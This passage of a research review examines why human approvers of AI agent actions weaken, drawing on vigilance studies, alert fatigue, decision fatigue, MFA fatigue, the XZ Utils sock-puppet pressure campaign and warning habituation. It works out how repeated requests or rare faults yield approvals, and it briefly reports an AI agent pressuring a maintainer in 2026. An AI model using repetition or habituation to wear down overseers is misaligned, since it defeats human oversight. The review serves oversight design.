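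Mackworth, who published the first results on the vigilance decrement in 1948, also tried to prevent it. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, a history of the research since then, report that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove it. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Jumping spiders also respond less and less during a long watch, and caffeine helps them.

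#### Sensitivity, criterion or lapses

Researchers have argued since the 1960s about whether tired observers see signals less well or just become more reluctant to report them. Two papers from 1963 came to opposite conclusions. Broadbent and Gregory found a change in criterion, with observers wanting more evidence before they reported a signal, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found a loss of sensitivity. (In an overseer, wanting more evidence means leniency.)

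By the late 1970s, most of the evidence suggested that detections declined because of a shift in the criterion, the observer's threshold for reporting a signal. Swets, one of the developers of signal detection theory, concluded that observers consistently became more reluctant to report signals, and that sensitivity fell by about 20% in the studies that found a significant drop. Parasuraman found that sensitivity declined only when events came quickly, at least one every 2.5 seconds, and the observer had to compare each one with a remembered standard. Then in 1995 See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found some loss of sensitivity in the vast majority of them.

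Some of that loss may be an artefact of how $d'$ is calculated. Observers in these experiments raise almost no false alarms to begin with. If they become more reluctant to report anything, their hits fall but their false alarms can barely decrease. The formula then gives a lower $d'$ even though the observers can see as well as before.

Thomson and colleagues tested whether the apparent loss of sensitivity over time is an artefact. They asked people to watch a stream of words for the names of four-legged animals. For one group, some of the other words named animals without four legs, and these lures caused more false alarms. When the researchers analysed only responses to the four-legged animals and the lures, people's threshold for responding still shifted over time, but the loss of sensitivity disappeared. Klein and Feltmate accept that such artefacts happen, but think it goes too far to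 conclude that sensitivity never declines.

More recent work also considers lapses, in which the person briefly stops paying attention and would miss even an obvious signal. Hemmerich and colleagues report that one study using a newer method found a change in criterion, a loss of sensitivity and more lapses. Later studies using the same method found firm evidence only for the change in criterion and the increase in lapses.

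Someone who approves an agent's commands also compares each one with a remembered idea of what is safe, but commands rarely arrive every 2.5 seconds for long. If Parasuraman was right, approval fatigue should consist mostly of leniency and lapses. This extrapolates from experiments with clock hands and flashing lights to shell commands, and it deserves little weight until an experiment reports how often people refuse harmless commands as well as harmful ones.

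The clock task also differs from approval work because an observer who drifts off stops responding, while an approver who drifts off may keep clicking "approve". The Sustained Attention to Response Task is a closer match. In it, people press a key for every digit except one, such as 3, and they still press when they shouldn't, even though the digits are easy to tell apart. Bedi, Russell and Helton (2024) associate these errors with a bias towards pressing. An overseer with a similar bias would approve out of habit and find it hard to stop in time, even when a bad command is easy to recognise.

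#### Why attention fails

According to *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement*, the predominant explanation for declining vigilance is that attention is limited, and watching for rare signals is hard mental work that uses it up faster than people can restore it. The rival explanation, underload, is that the task is so dull that the mind wanders. Resource-control theory, a compromise between the two, holds that the supply of attention stays the same but people get worse at keeping it on the task. The paper's main result, that control over attention declined along with vigilance, fits this compromise.

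These theories imply different remedies. If prompts drain people, a company should send fewer or simpler ones, but if prompts bore people, simpler ones could worsen the decline and more varied decisions might help. Mackworth's telephone call is hard to explain with the depletion theory, because answering the phone is not much of a rest. But Klein and Feltmate doubt that any single theory will explain the decrement, and think that several causes often operate at once.

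### Alert fatigue among doctors

Doctors have a similar problem with software alerts. An electronic health record may warn that two drugs interact, or remind the doctor that a patient is due for a vaccine, and the doctor accepts or dismisses the message. Alert fatigue is the tendency to dismiss such messages after seeing too many of them. Carelessly dismissing an alert is like carelessly approving a request, because each is the click that lets people get on with their work.

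Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York who received about 1.27 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts over three and a half years. The researchers wanted to know whether clinicians were overloaded, with too much to sort through at once, or desensitised, so that each alert lost its effect as it became familiar.

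The number of patients or appointments a clinician had made no detectable difference to how often they accepted reminders. Acceptance was lower when more reminders came up in each appointment and when more of them were repeats, meaning that the same clinician had already seen the same reminder about the same patient that year. Each additional reminder per appointment was associated with a 30% lower chance of acceptance, which would reduce an acceptance rate of 20% to 14%. Each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeats was associated with a 10% lower chance.

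The researchers found little sign of desensitisation. They followed six new reminders from their launch, and acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one, a flu vaccine reminder. Patients who came in late in the season had probably had the vaccine elsewhere. Six reminders are not many, though, and in an earlier study of a different kind of alert, which invited doctors to recruit patients for a clinical trial, the response rate fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

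Clinicians may ignore repeated reminders for reasons other than fatigue. If a reminder didn't apply to a patient in March, it probably doesn't apply in June. When clinicians had dismissed a reminder the first time, they dismissed 88% of its repeats, compared with 52% when they had accepted it. A rested clinician might well do the same, so some alert fatigue looks like a reasonable response to repetitive software. It is still risky, because a clinician who has stopped reading a familiar message won't notice when it does apply.

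Clinicians dismissed more than 99% of the drug alerts. Many of those dismissals may have been correct, but the study was observational, and Ancker and colleagues could not check each one.

### Decision fatigue and willpower

Decision fatigue is the idea that making decisions is itself tiring and makes later decisions worse. If it is real and large, it should affect any overseer with a long queue, even one whose cases are varied and interesting.

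The most famous evidence comes from Israeli parole hearings. Danziger and colleagues (2011) found that judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and nearly none by the end, and that the rate returned to about 65% after a food break. They suggested that tired judges fall back on the safe and simple answer, which is to refuse parole. If so, fatigue would make a programmer approve requests instead, because approving is the easier answer for them.

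Critics soon questioned the order of the cases. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) reported that prisoners without a lawyer, who get parole less often, tended to come last before a break. Glöckner (2016) used simulations to show that sensible scheduling could produce part of the pattern. Favourable rulings take longer, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will mostly give unfavourable rulings then. *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) adds that an unpublished replication found a weaker effect and that later studies of judges have had mixed results. Fatigue may have affected the judges, but it is very unlikely to explain the whole fall in favourable rulings from 65% to almost nothing.

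The theory behind decision fatigue has held up less well. It grew out of ego depletion, psychologist Roy Baumeister's idea that willpower is a limited store. In a typical test, people do two tasks that demand self-control, and researchers check whether they do worse on the second than people whose first task was easy.

Hagger and colleagues (2016) ran such a test in 23 laboratories with more than 2,000 people and found a difference of 0.04 standard deviations, which they could not distinguish from zero. Vohs and colleagues (2021) tried again with 36 laboratories and about 3,500 people and found 0.06. Dang and colleagues (2021), using different tasks in 12 laboratories, found a statistically significant effect of 0.10. An effect this small would hardly matter to an overseer. But the tasks took minutes, so the results can't rule out that people get worse over a ten-hour shift.

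Studies of people at work have often reported that their decisions get worse as they make more of them. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* cites research by Linder and colleagues that found doctors prescribed more antibiotics as their shifts went on, perhaps because writing a prescription is quicker than explaining why the patient doesn't need one. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* includes a study of 605,835 earnings forecasts, which found that financial analysts were less accurate on days when they issued many of them.

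Andersson and colleagues object that researchers in this field usually look for patterns after the fact. Almost any change during the day can then be attributed to fatigue, since a tired doctor might prescribe more (to end the visit sooner) or less (to avoid the effort). Andersson's team therefore published its predictions before getting the data. The data covered 231,076 calls to a Swedish medical advice line, answered by 174 nurses. After each call, a nurse rates how urgently the patient needs to see someone, on a five-level scale. The team predicted that tired nurses would more often choose the rating they usually gave for that type of complaint, and that they would give higher ratings to be safe.

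The study's best comparison came from the early afternoon, when the morning and afternoon shifts overlap. The morning nurses had worked for 6.5 hours on average and taken about 26 calls, while the afternoon nurses had worked for a little over half an hour and taken about four. Both groups received calls from the same queue in practically random order, so differences between patients could not explain a difference in ratings. The morning nurses rated calls 0.07 points more urgent, and their odds of choosing their usual rating were 7% higher, but both differences were compatible with zero. A second comparison, of calls just before and just after a break, found small differences in the opposite direction to the one predicted. In all four tests, the data were at least 22 times more likely if fatigue had no effect than if it had the predicted effect.

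In the same records, nurses gave the highest rating to 14.8% of calls at about eight in the morning, 19.3% at about six in the evening and 21.1% around midnight. The share probably rises because different patients call at night, when other clinics are closed, though the pattern looks just like decision fatigue.

This is the best single test of decision fatigue among the studies here, but software guided the nurses through each call, which may have supported their judgement. The researchers also measured whether ratings shifted, not whether they were correct. If tired nurses had missed more heart attacks and also sent more healthy people to hospital, the average rating might not have changed.

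### What is left of fatigue

People miss rare signals more often during a long, monotonous watch. Researchers have found this repeatedly since the 1940s, although they still disagree about the cause. Lack of sleep also clearly impairs performance. Klein and Feltmate describe a test in which people press a button as soon as a timer appears, and even a three-minute version detects the effect of partial sleep loss. Little evidence still supports the claim that each decision uses up some willpower. The broader claim that people make worse decisions towards the end of a normal working day may be true in some jobs, but the most careful tests did not support it.

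Approving an agent's commands is more like watching Mackworth's clock than taking the nurses' calls. A nurse spends several minutes talking to a worried person whose problem differs from the last one. A permission prompt takes seconds, and the command is nearly always fine. So a reviewer might handle twenty complicated cases in a day without getting noticeably worse, but stop paying close attention within half an hour of approving routine commands. If that is right, the number of decisions matters less than how alike they are and how rarely one of them is bad.

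### Twice the code and no more reversals

One fear is that AI systems will produce more work than people can check, and that quality will collapse. A mid-sized software firm came close to testing this in June 2025, when its chief technology officer told engineers to double their output with AI within a year. The firm measured output by the number of merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague normally reviews before it joins the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at the firm, from January 2024 to April 2026.

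Pull requests per active developer rose from 21 a month to 44. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix in the same project than with a new feature.

Over the same period, the number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that got a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review grew from about 19% to 84% of pull requests.

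Fatigue may have had nothing to do with this. The typical reviewer wrote about three reviews with comments each month both before and after the change, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. People seem to have done as much careful reviewing as before and approved the rest without comment. A well-rested reviewer with the same queue and the same hours might have done the same. AI-written changes got about 9% more human comments than other changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month, so reviewers were not singling out the AI's work for neglect.

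Similar declines have occurred elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that by June 2026, human review comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level for changes made with AI and 46% for changes made without it. The share of changes without AI that got a formal human review stayed at about 80%, so a manager who tracked only that figure would have missed the decline. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, 79% of merged pull requests co-written by people and AI had no review or comment from anyone but the contributor.

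The flat revert rate is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. Many of the old comments may have been about style and prevented few serious faults, or the automated reviewers may have caught what the humans no longer looked for. He et al. can't tell which explanation is right, and they warn that the revert rate doesn't measure defects, incidents or code that is hard to maintain.

Developers revert a change only if someone notices a problem, and people who read less code will probably notice fewer problems. Most of the AI-written changes date from the study's final months, and some faults take longer than that to surface. Developers also often repair a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold by April 2026, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests by the same estimate. The researchers could not determine whether those fixes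 repaired old code or the new AI-written code.

The revert rate is also an average over changes that are nearly all harmless, so it would barely move if reviewers began to miss the one change in ten thousand that exposes customers' data.

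## Attrition: repeating a request until refusal gives way

Someone who gets a refusal can usually ask again. Repetition may wear an overseer down, but it also works on overseers who don't change at all, so success on the fiftieth attempt isn't enough to show that the overseer's resistance weakened.

### The arithmetic of asking again

Suppose a reviewer has a 2% chance of approving a certain bad request whenever it arrives, perhaps because they misread one screen in fifty. If each attempt is independent of the others, the chance of at least one approval in 50 requests is

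$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 0.64$$

Suppose a reviewer is as careful at the fiftieth request as at the first. Refusing 98% of the time would not be enough to keep the chance of approving at least one of the fifty requests below 5%. The reviewer would have to refuse about 99.9% of the time.

Now suppose that each refusal costs the reviewer some effort, such as rereading the request or defending the decision, and that this makes the next refusal harder. The chance of approval starts at 2% and rises by 0.2 percentage points after every refusal, so that request number $k$ succeeds with probability $p_k = 0.02 + 0.002(k-1)$. The chance of at least one approval in $n$ requests is then

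$$1 - \prod_{k=1}^{n} (1 - p_k)$$

| Requests made | Chance of an approval so far, constant 2% | Chance of an approval so far, rising from 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 26% |
| 25 | 40% | 68% |
| 50 | 64% | 97% |

Strictly, only the rising chance is attrition, because repetition changes the overseer's condition only in that case. The two columns are still close after ten requests, so a few repeats would not be enough to tell which process was at work.

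A 2% chance of approval can also come from differences between people. For example, two reviewers in a hundred might always approve this request while the others never would. Asking the same reviewer fifty times would then be no better than asking once, but asking fifty different reviewers would still give a 64% chance of at least one approval. Passing each repeat to a new reviewer therefore protects reviewers from being worn down, but also gives the requester another chance of finding a lenient one.

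### What data would tell the two apart

The obvious way to measure attrition is to track the approval rate at each attempt among reviewers who have refused every earlier one. The rate should stay flat if the chance of approval is constant and rise if repetition wears reviewers down.

This measurement is misleading if some reviewers are more lenient than others. Suppose half of them approve 4% of the time and the other half never approve. The approval rate at the first request is 2%. By the fiftieth, most of the lenient reviewers have already approved and are no longer counted, so the rate among those who remain is about 0.5%, even though no reviewer became stricter. In real data, the same effect could hide a rise in reviewers' willingness to approve.

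An experiment can avoid this by randomly assigning how many similar requests each reviewer must refuse before everyone gets the same test request. If reviewers who have just refused thirty requests approve the test request more often than those who have refused none, and the difference disappears after a night's sleep, the refusals probably wore them down. The experiment would need over 1,000 reviewers in each group to tell a 2% approval rate from a 4% one with reasonable confidence.

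Fatigue may not be the only reason approval rates rise when a request is repeated. A reviewer could reasonably take thirty requests from the same person as weak evidence of real need. A fresh reviewer who saw the whole history would have that evidence without the fatigue.

### One yes is enough

A refusal usually leaves the question open, because the requester can come back tomorrow, reword the request or try someone else. An approval is often final, because the agent then deletes the folder or sends the money, and a later refusal can't undo that. In those cases one approval is enough, so the overseer has to refuse every time to prevent the action.

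Some of this asymmetry is desirable, because reviewers refuse good requests too, and a requester who has fixed the problem should be able to ask again. The risk comes from combining unlimited attempts with an approval that nobody can undo. If the reviewer could withdraw a mistaken approval before it had any effect, even a 64% chance of getting one would matter much less.

People usually get bored or embarrassed long before asking for something a fiftieth time, which gives overseers some protection. Software has no such limit, and in 2026 an AI agent pressured the maintainer of a software project.

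Login prompts are a familiar example of repeated requests. Many companies require a second check after the password, often a phone message with a button to approve the login. An intruder with a stolen password can trigger these messages repeatedly until the employee approves one, by mistake or to make them stop. Security staff call this MFA fatigue, after "multi-factor authentication". Despite the name, the attack could work without wearing the employee down, because even a small, constant chance of a mistaken tap adds up over many prompts.

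In 2022 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency advised organisations to move to login methods that resist phishing, such as physical security keys. For those that could not yet do so, it recommended number matching, in which the employee must type a number shown on the login screen into their phone. An employee who did not start the login cannot see that number, so a tired or careless tap is no longer enough. This helps whichever process is at work. An intruder can still phone the employee and trick them into entering the number, but that is deception and needs a different defence.

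### Sleep loss and a second request

In *Sleep deprivation and false confessions* (2016), Frenda, Berkowitz and colleagues tested whether exhausted people are more likely to give in. They repeatedly warned 88 students not to press the Escape key during computer tasks, because doing so could destroy study data. About a week after the first session, half the students slept for eight hours in the laboratory and the other half stayed awake all night. In the morning, the researchers gave each student a written account of their time in the study, which falsely said they had pressed the key in the first session. They asked each student to type their name to confirm it. If a student refused, the researchers immediately showed them the statement again and encouraged them again to sign.

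| | Rested students | Students awake all night |
|---|---|---|
| Signed at the first request | 8 of 44 (18%) | 22 of 44 (50%) |
| Refused, then signed at the second | 9 of 36 (25%) | 8 of 22 (36%) |
| Signed in total | 17 of 44 (39%) | 30 of 44 (68%) |

The students saw the same kind of statement and had the same reason to reject it, so the gap at the first request is good evidence of state-based influence. The odds of signing were 4.5 times higher without sleep, though the study was small and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.7 to 11.8. Failure to read the statement does not seem to explain the gap, since only two students failed a check on whether they were reading and understanding the materials, and leaving them out did not change the result. Mood did not explain the gap either.

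Asking rested students again, moments after they refused, more than doubled the number who signed. The second request may have worn down their refusal, but the result also fits a constant chance of signing. If every rested student had an 18% chance of signing each time someone asked, about six or seven of the 36 refusers would have signed the second time, which is close to the nine who did. Students also learn from a second request that their first answer was unwelcome. Frenda and colleagues asked every refuser again immediately, so the results can't separate these explanations. To separate them, the study would have needed to give some refusers a rest before asking again.

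The students did not know what signing would lead to, and they were not protecting anyone else. A person guarding a hospital's computers might hold out longer. A whole night without sleep is also much more exhausting than an ordinary shift.

Other experiments suggest that timing and the type of request matter. *Midnight Confessions* (Scherr, Miller and Kassin, 2014) found that 60 participants were more likely to confess at the time of day that suited them least, such as the morning for evening people. By contrast, in *Sleep and interrogation*, Krizan, Miller and Meissner (2021) had some of their 143 participants cut their sleep by up to four hours a night for two nights, then asked everyone about crimes they had really committed. Those who slept less admitted to similar offences but gave less detail.

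So tiredness did not simply make people more cooperative. Tired people may give whichever response takes less effort, and typing a name to end an argument is easier than describing an old crime in detail. For an overseer, the easier response is usually approval.

#### Does refusing wear people down?

None of these experiments tested whether refusing is itself tiring, but *Mechanisms of Self-Regulatory Decline in Accusatorial Interrogations* (Heemskerk, Smalarz and colleagues, 2025) came closer. The researchers asked students 20 questions about past misdeeds. In one group, each denial brought 32 tedious follow-up questions, and students were told that frequent admissions would mean meeting a police officer. A second group got the same follow-up questions regardless of their answers, and a third got none. The researchers then timed how long the students kept working on unsolvable word puzzles.

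Across two experiments, students who had faced follow-up questions each time they chose to deny something tried for about 8.5 minutes. Those who had faced the same questions without choosing to deny anything tried for 10 minutes, and those who had faced none tried for nearly 11. Only the difference between the first and last groups was statistically significant in the full sample. This gives some support to the idea that defending a refusal drains people more than answering tedious questions does, but the effect is small.

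The second experiment also reversed the order for some students, who struggled with the impossible puzzles before the interview. If drained people are easier to wear down, these students should have admitted to more misdeeds when denials were penalized, but there was no measurable increase. Heemskerk and colleagues suspect that the puzzles were too mild to drain anyone much. There may also have been little effect to find, since the theory of limited willpower has fared poorly in large replications. The rising chance in the worked example is therefore plausible, but nobody has measured how fast it rises or shown that it rises in overseers at all.

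### Long interrogations and false confessions

Police interrogation is the best-documented setting in which people keep pressing someone who keeps refusing. *False Confessions in the Post-DNA World* (Drizin and Leo, 2004) collects 125 confessions that later evidence proved false. DNA ruled out some of the suspects, others had been in jail at the time of the crime, and in a few cases the crime had never happened.

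Drizin and Leo could establish the length of the interrogation in 44 cases. The average was 16.3 hours. Only 7 lasted less than six hours, and 22 lasted more than twelve. By comparison, 631 investigators in a survey cited by Kassin et al. (2025) estimated that a typical interrogation lasts 1.6 hours, and that their own longest had lasted a little over four hours on average.

These figures are less precise than they look. Some came from newspapers, and Drizin and Leo warn that lawyers sometimes report the whole time in custody as interrogation. Kassin et al. add that the times include breaks. Many of the cases were murders, and police probably question suspects for longer about a murder than about shoplifting, so a comparison with routine interviews exaggerates the difference.

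Longer interrogations would produce more confessions even if suspects never tired. Suppose an innocent suspect had the same 5% chance of giving in every hour. Two hours of questioning would produce a false confession about 10% of the time, and sixteen hours about 56% of the time. Drizin and Leo describe interrogators wearing down suspects' resistance, which may well be accurate, but the length of the interrogations alone can't establish it. Police also tend to stop once they have a confession, so the length of an interrogation partly reflects how long the suspect held out.

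Besides repeating the question, interrogators isolate suspects, reject their denials and, in the United States, may lie about the evidence. An overseer can normally leave the room, so we can't infer from the figures how often overseers would yield. But the figures show that some innocent people eventually agree to a statement that could send them to prison for life, despite almost every long-term reason not to.

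*The Assessment of Disputed Confessions*, by John E. Reid and Associates, calls the length of interrogations an "inadequately understood" risk. The company has an interest in the matter because the most influential American interrogation method is named after it, but the point is fair. Even *How sleep and fatigue shape statements in evidence*, which considers exhaustion a real danger, calls the experimental evidence preliminary and accepts that nobody has established how much fatigue it takes to have an effect.

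Courts and lawmakers have set limits on long interrogations anyway. In 1944 the US Supreme Court held that 36 hours of continuous interrogation was inherently coercive. The rules in England and Wales entitle a detained suspect to at least eight hours of uninterrupted rest in every 24. A rule like this protects suspects without requiring proof that a particular suspect was too tired to decide.

### The XZ Utils case

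XZ Utils is a free data-compression program that many versions of the Linux operating system include. For years Lasse Collin maintained it alone, in his spare time. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs the attack on the program from public emails and code records.

In October 2021 a contributor using the name Jia Tan sent in a small, harmless change, and more useful changes followed. On 22 April 2022 an account named Jigar Kumar complained that Collin had not accepted one of them, although he had accepted four others. On 19 May an account named Dennis Ens asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of XZ. Collin apologised for being slow, explained that his resources were too limited, and said that Tan might have a bigger role in the future.

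Kumar complained again on 27 May. On 7 June he claimed that Collin had lost interest and that nothing would improve without a new maintainer. Collin replied that he had not lost interest, but his "ability to care" was limited, mostly because of long-term mental health problems. He also reminded the list that this was "an unpaid hobby project". Six days later Kumar accused him of choking the project. On 21 June Ens expressed sympathy about Collin's health and urged him to hand over part of the work, and Kumar wrote again the next day. On 29 June Collin answered that Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already" and that a change was under way.

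Tan could add code directly by the end of 2022 and first published a release in March 2023. In February 2024 Tan published a new release with a hidden backdoor that would have let an attacker run commands on affected computers without logging in. Tan and several little-known accounts then pressed Linux distributions to adopt the new version quickly.

Andres Freund, a software developer at Microsoft, stopped the attack. According to The Intercept's *The Other Players Who Helped (Almost) Make the World’s Biggest Backdoor Hack*, Freund noticed a program using more processing power than expected and investigated. He privately alerted Debian, one of the main Linux distributions, on 28 March 2024 and published a warning the next day. Debian immediately went back to an older version. Collin removed Tan's access and released a clean version in May.

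#### What people know and what they infer

The emails, their dates and the transfer of authority are on record. Collin, writing under his username Larhzu, confirms in *xz backdoor* that Tan created and signed the releases that contained the backdoor.

Most observers believe that Kumar and Ens were sock puppets, meaning fake identities made to look like independent users. The evidence is strong but circumstantial. Many of the email addresses appear nowhere else online, even in leaked data. The Intercept reports that some accounts' encryption keys dated from the same day as their first message or a few days earlier, though people can replace the keys on an old account. A system administrator at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told the outlet that the pattern fits a coordinated campaign but could be coincidence.

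In *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure*, Corbet (2024) considers it clear in retrospect that the complaints were meant to make Collin accept another maintainer. Corbet finds it plausible that a government paid for the operation, but calls this speculation.

It is harder to know whether the pressure worked. Collin suggested a bigger role for Tan on 19 May, after one complaint and one question, and before the harshest messages. He also told the mailing list that he had long been thinking about finding a co-maintainer. Tan had been helping for months, and Corbet points out that well-paid, unstressed maintainers also welcome help. Even a rested Collin might have promoted Tan, because the attack also used deception, with Tan's good work serving as misleading evidence of Tan's intentions.

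The timeline contains only seven messages from Kumar and Ens over two months, far fewer than the fifty requests in the worked example. If these messages wore Collin down, it was probably because he was already close to his limit and had said so in public. They may have brought the handover forward or made him less cautious about it, but the record isn't enough to tell whether they did.

The case also shows that an approval can stay in effect after the reasons for giving it no longer hold. Collin did not have to approve the backdoor, because he had already given Tan the authority to add code without asking. A reader commenting on Corbet's article observed that the defenders in this case, like attackers in the old saying, needed to be lucky only once. That was true because Freund found the backdoor before it had spread widely. Even so, according to *XZ Utils backdoor*, researchers at the security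 company Binarly found in August 2025 that several ready-made Debian system images containing it could still be downloaded. Debian's developers declined to remove them, saying they had left them up as historical artefacts.

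## Conditioning: how rare faults, false alarms and irregular rewards train an overseer

Conditioning means shaping an overseer's habits through a pattern of alarms, rewards and uneventful approvals. Each false alarm or uneventful approval changes what the overseer expects next time, so the overseer can become careless without being tired or pressed for an answer. People respond less to a warning they have seen many times, miss more faults when faults are rare, and persist with behaviour that is rewarded only occasionally. Much of this is sensible learning, so the harmful part is hard to identify.

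### Habituation to repeated warnings

Habituation is a weakening response to something that keeps happening. On one common account, the brain stores a model of what it has seen and compares each new sight with it. If the two match, the person relies on the stored model and pays less attention to what is there. Attention recovers after a break, or when something looks different.

Habituation to warnings starts quickly. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains as they looked at security warnings. Activity in the visual areas dropped sharply the second time a person saw a warning and kept falling after that.

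Weaker brain activity doesn't have to mean worse decisions, so *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) also measured behavior. For three weeks, 102 students installed and ranked phone apps every weekday. They had to reject any app that asked for one of four risky permissions, such as deleting their photos or charging their credit card, and they passed a quiz on these permissions before starting. They saw about five permission warnings a day. Over the three weeks, the share of risky apps they rejected fell from 87% to 64%.

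Five warnings a day would not exhaust anyone, but the students may have learned from experience. The researchers had secretly made sure that the apps were safe, so nothing bad happened to anyone who installed one.

The researchers randomly assigned some students to warnings that kept changing in appearance, while the others always saw the same design. Both groups rejected 87% of risky apps at the start. By the end, students with changing warnings rejected 76%, and students with the unchanging design rejected 55%. The permissions were equally risky in both groups and the installations equally uneventful, so what students had learned about the danger can't easily explain the 21-point gap. That part of the decline looks like state-based influence. The 11-point fall among students with changing warnings could come from either state-based influence or what they had learned about the danger.

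In a companion experiment, Vance and colleagues showed people in a brain scanner 260 warnings a day for five days. Their attention partly recovered overnight but still declined overall.

### False alarms

People also ignore warnings because the warnings are usually wrong. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) recorded how Chrome and Firefox users responded to more than 25 million security warnings. Warnings about malware and phishing sites were almost always correct, and users clicked through 9% to 23% of them. Certificate warnings, which appear when a browser can't confirm a website's identity, are often false alarms caused by a badly configured site. Firefox users clicked through 33% of certificate warnings, and Chrome users clicked through 70%.

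The most common certificate error made up 56% of Chrome's certificate warnings, and users clicked through it 82% of the time. They clicked through warnings about expired certificates, which were much rarer, 57% of the time. This difference looks like habituation, but it would also be sensible if the common error was usually harmless. Akhawe and Felt accept that clicking through false warnings may be "safe and rational", but they worry that people then dismiss the real ones too. Nearly half of the Chrome users who clicked through a certificate warning did so within 1.5 seconds, which is enough time to recognise the warning but hardly enough to consider whether this one might be different.

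Chrome also repeated the warning each time someone returned to the same site, while Firefox remembered the user's decision by default. Some of the gap between the browsers may therefore come from people dismissing the same false alarm repeatedly. Weinberger and Felt argue in *A Week to Remember* that repeating a warning the user believes is false makes the browser less trustworthy and brings no security benefit.

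People can learn to ignore an alarm even when it is accurate by ordinary standards. Suppose an automated monitor flags 90% of an agent's bad actions and 2% of its good ones, and one action in 1,000 is bad. Among 10,000 actions, it will flag 9 of the 10 bad ones and about 200 good ones, so about 96% of the flags a person reads will be false.

The case that habituation is the main problem has weakened as browsers have improved. Malkin and Egelman (2018), in *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings*, asked more than 6,000 people about a real warning when they saw it. People gave many different reasons for their decisions, and no single failure such as habituation dominated. But surveys are a poor way to detect habituation, because someone who clicked by reflex can usually think of a reason when asked. The students' experiment avoids that problem and suggests that habituation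 is a real cause, though only one of several.

### When faults are rare

An overseer may have to find a fault without any warning. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed in 2005 that people are much worse at finding targets when they are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) reports that people searching cluttered pictures missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The effect comes from how seldom targets appear, whereas the vigilance decrement comes from time on watch. It occurs even when people can look for as long as they like.

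Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that about 1% of all cases had cancer. The hospital's 14 radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where half had cancer, and missed 12%. All six found the same 7 of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic.

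The radiologists knew that the laboratory session was a study, so rarity was not the only difference. Evans and colleagues argue that the radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where the patients seemed real, which would have reduced the effect. Interruptions and a heavier workload in the clinic might still explain some of it.

People may miss extremely rare targets even more often than rare ones. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a study of a baggage-screening game in which players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An overseer watching for catastrophic behavior by an AI system is presumably looking for something even rarer.

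#### A stricter standard of proof, or giving up early

Researchers disagree about why this happens. People might demand more evidence before they call something a target, which is a change in criterion. They might also stop looking sooner and never reach the target.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, searchers' criterion shifted by 1.8 standard deviations towards answering "nothing there", but their sensitivity did not reliably change. The true shift is probably smaller, because small studies reported the most extreme results, which can be a sign of publication bias. Professional searchers and novices did not differ significantly.

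The mammogram results fit less well. The radiologists wrongly flagged 27% of healthy cases in the laboratory and 20% in the clinic. With these rates, the formulas for sensitivity and criterion give a $d'$ of 1.79 and a $c$ of −0.28 in the laboratory, and 1.37 and 0.16 in the clinic. The radiologists were more reluctant to report cancer in the clinic, but they may also have been worse at recognising it. The apparent loss of sensitivity is uncertain because there were only 50 cancers and the difference in false alarms could be due to chance.

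Good evidence also supports early stopping. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* cites eye-tracking studies in which radiologists never looked directly at the area around the cancer in more than a third of the cases they missed. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, interventions that reduced the effect also made people search for about a quarter of a second longer before deciding nothing was there. People who stop early answer "nothing there" more often, so early stopping can look like a change in criterion.

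However, early stopping can't be the whole explanation. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*, studied people who watched a continuously changing display, with no separate pictures to give up on. They attribute the effect in this task to the amount of evidence needed to trigger a response. Someone watching an agent's live activity is in a similar position, while someone approving a queue of long requests can also stop reading a request early.

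Fleck and Mitroff found another cause. They asked 20 people to search pictures for tools and let half of them correct their previous answer by pressing a key.

| Pictures that contained a tool | Tools missed, no corrections allowed | Tools missed, corrections allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

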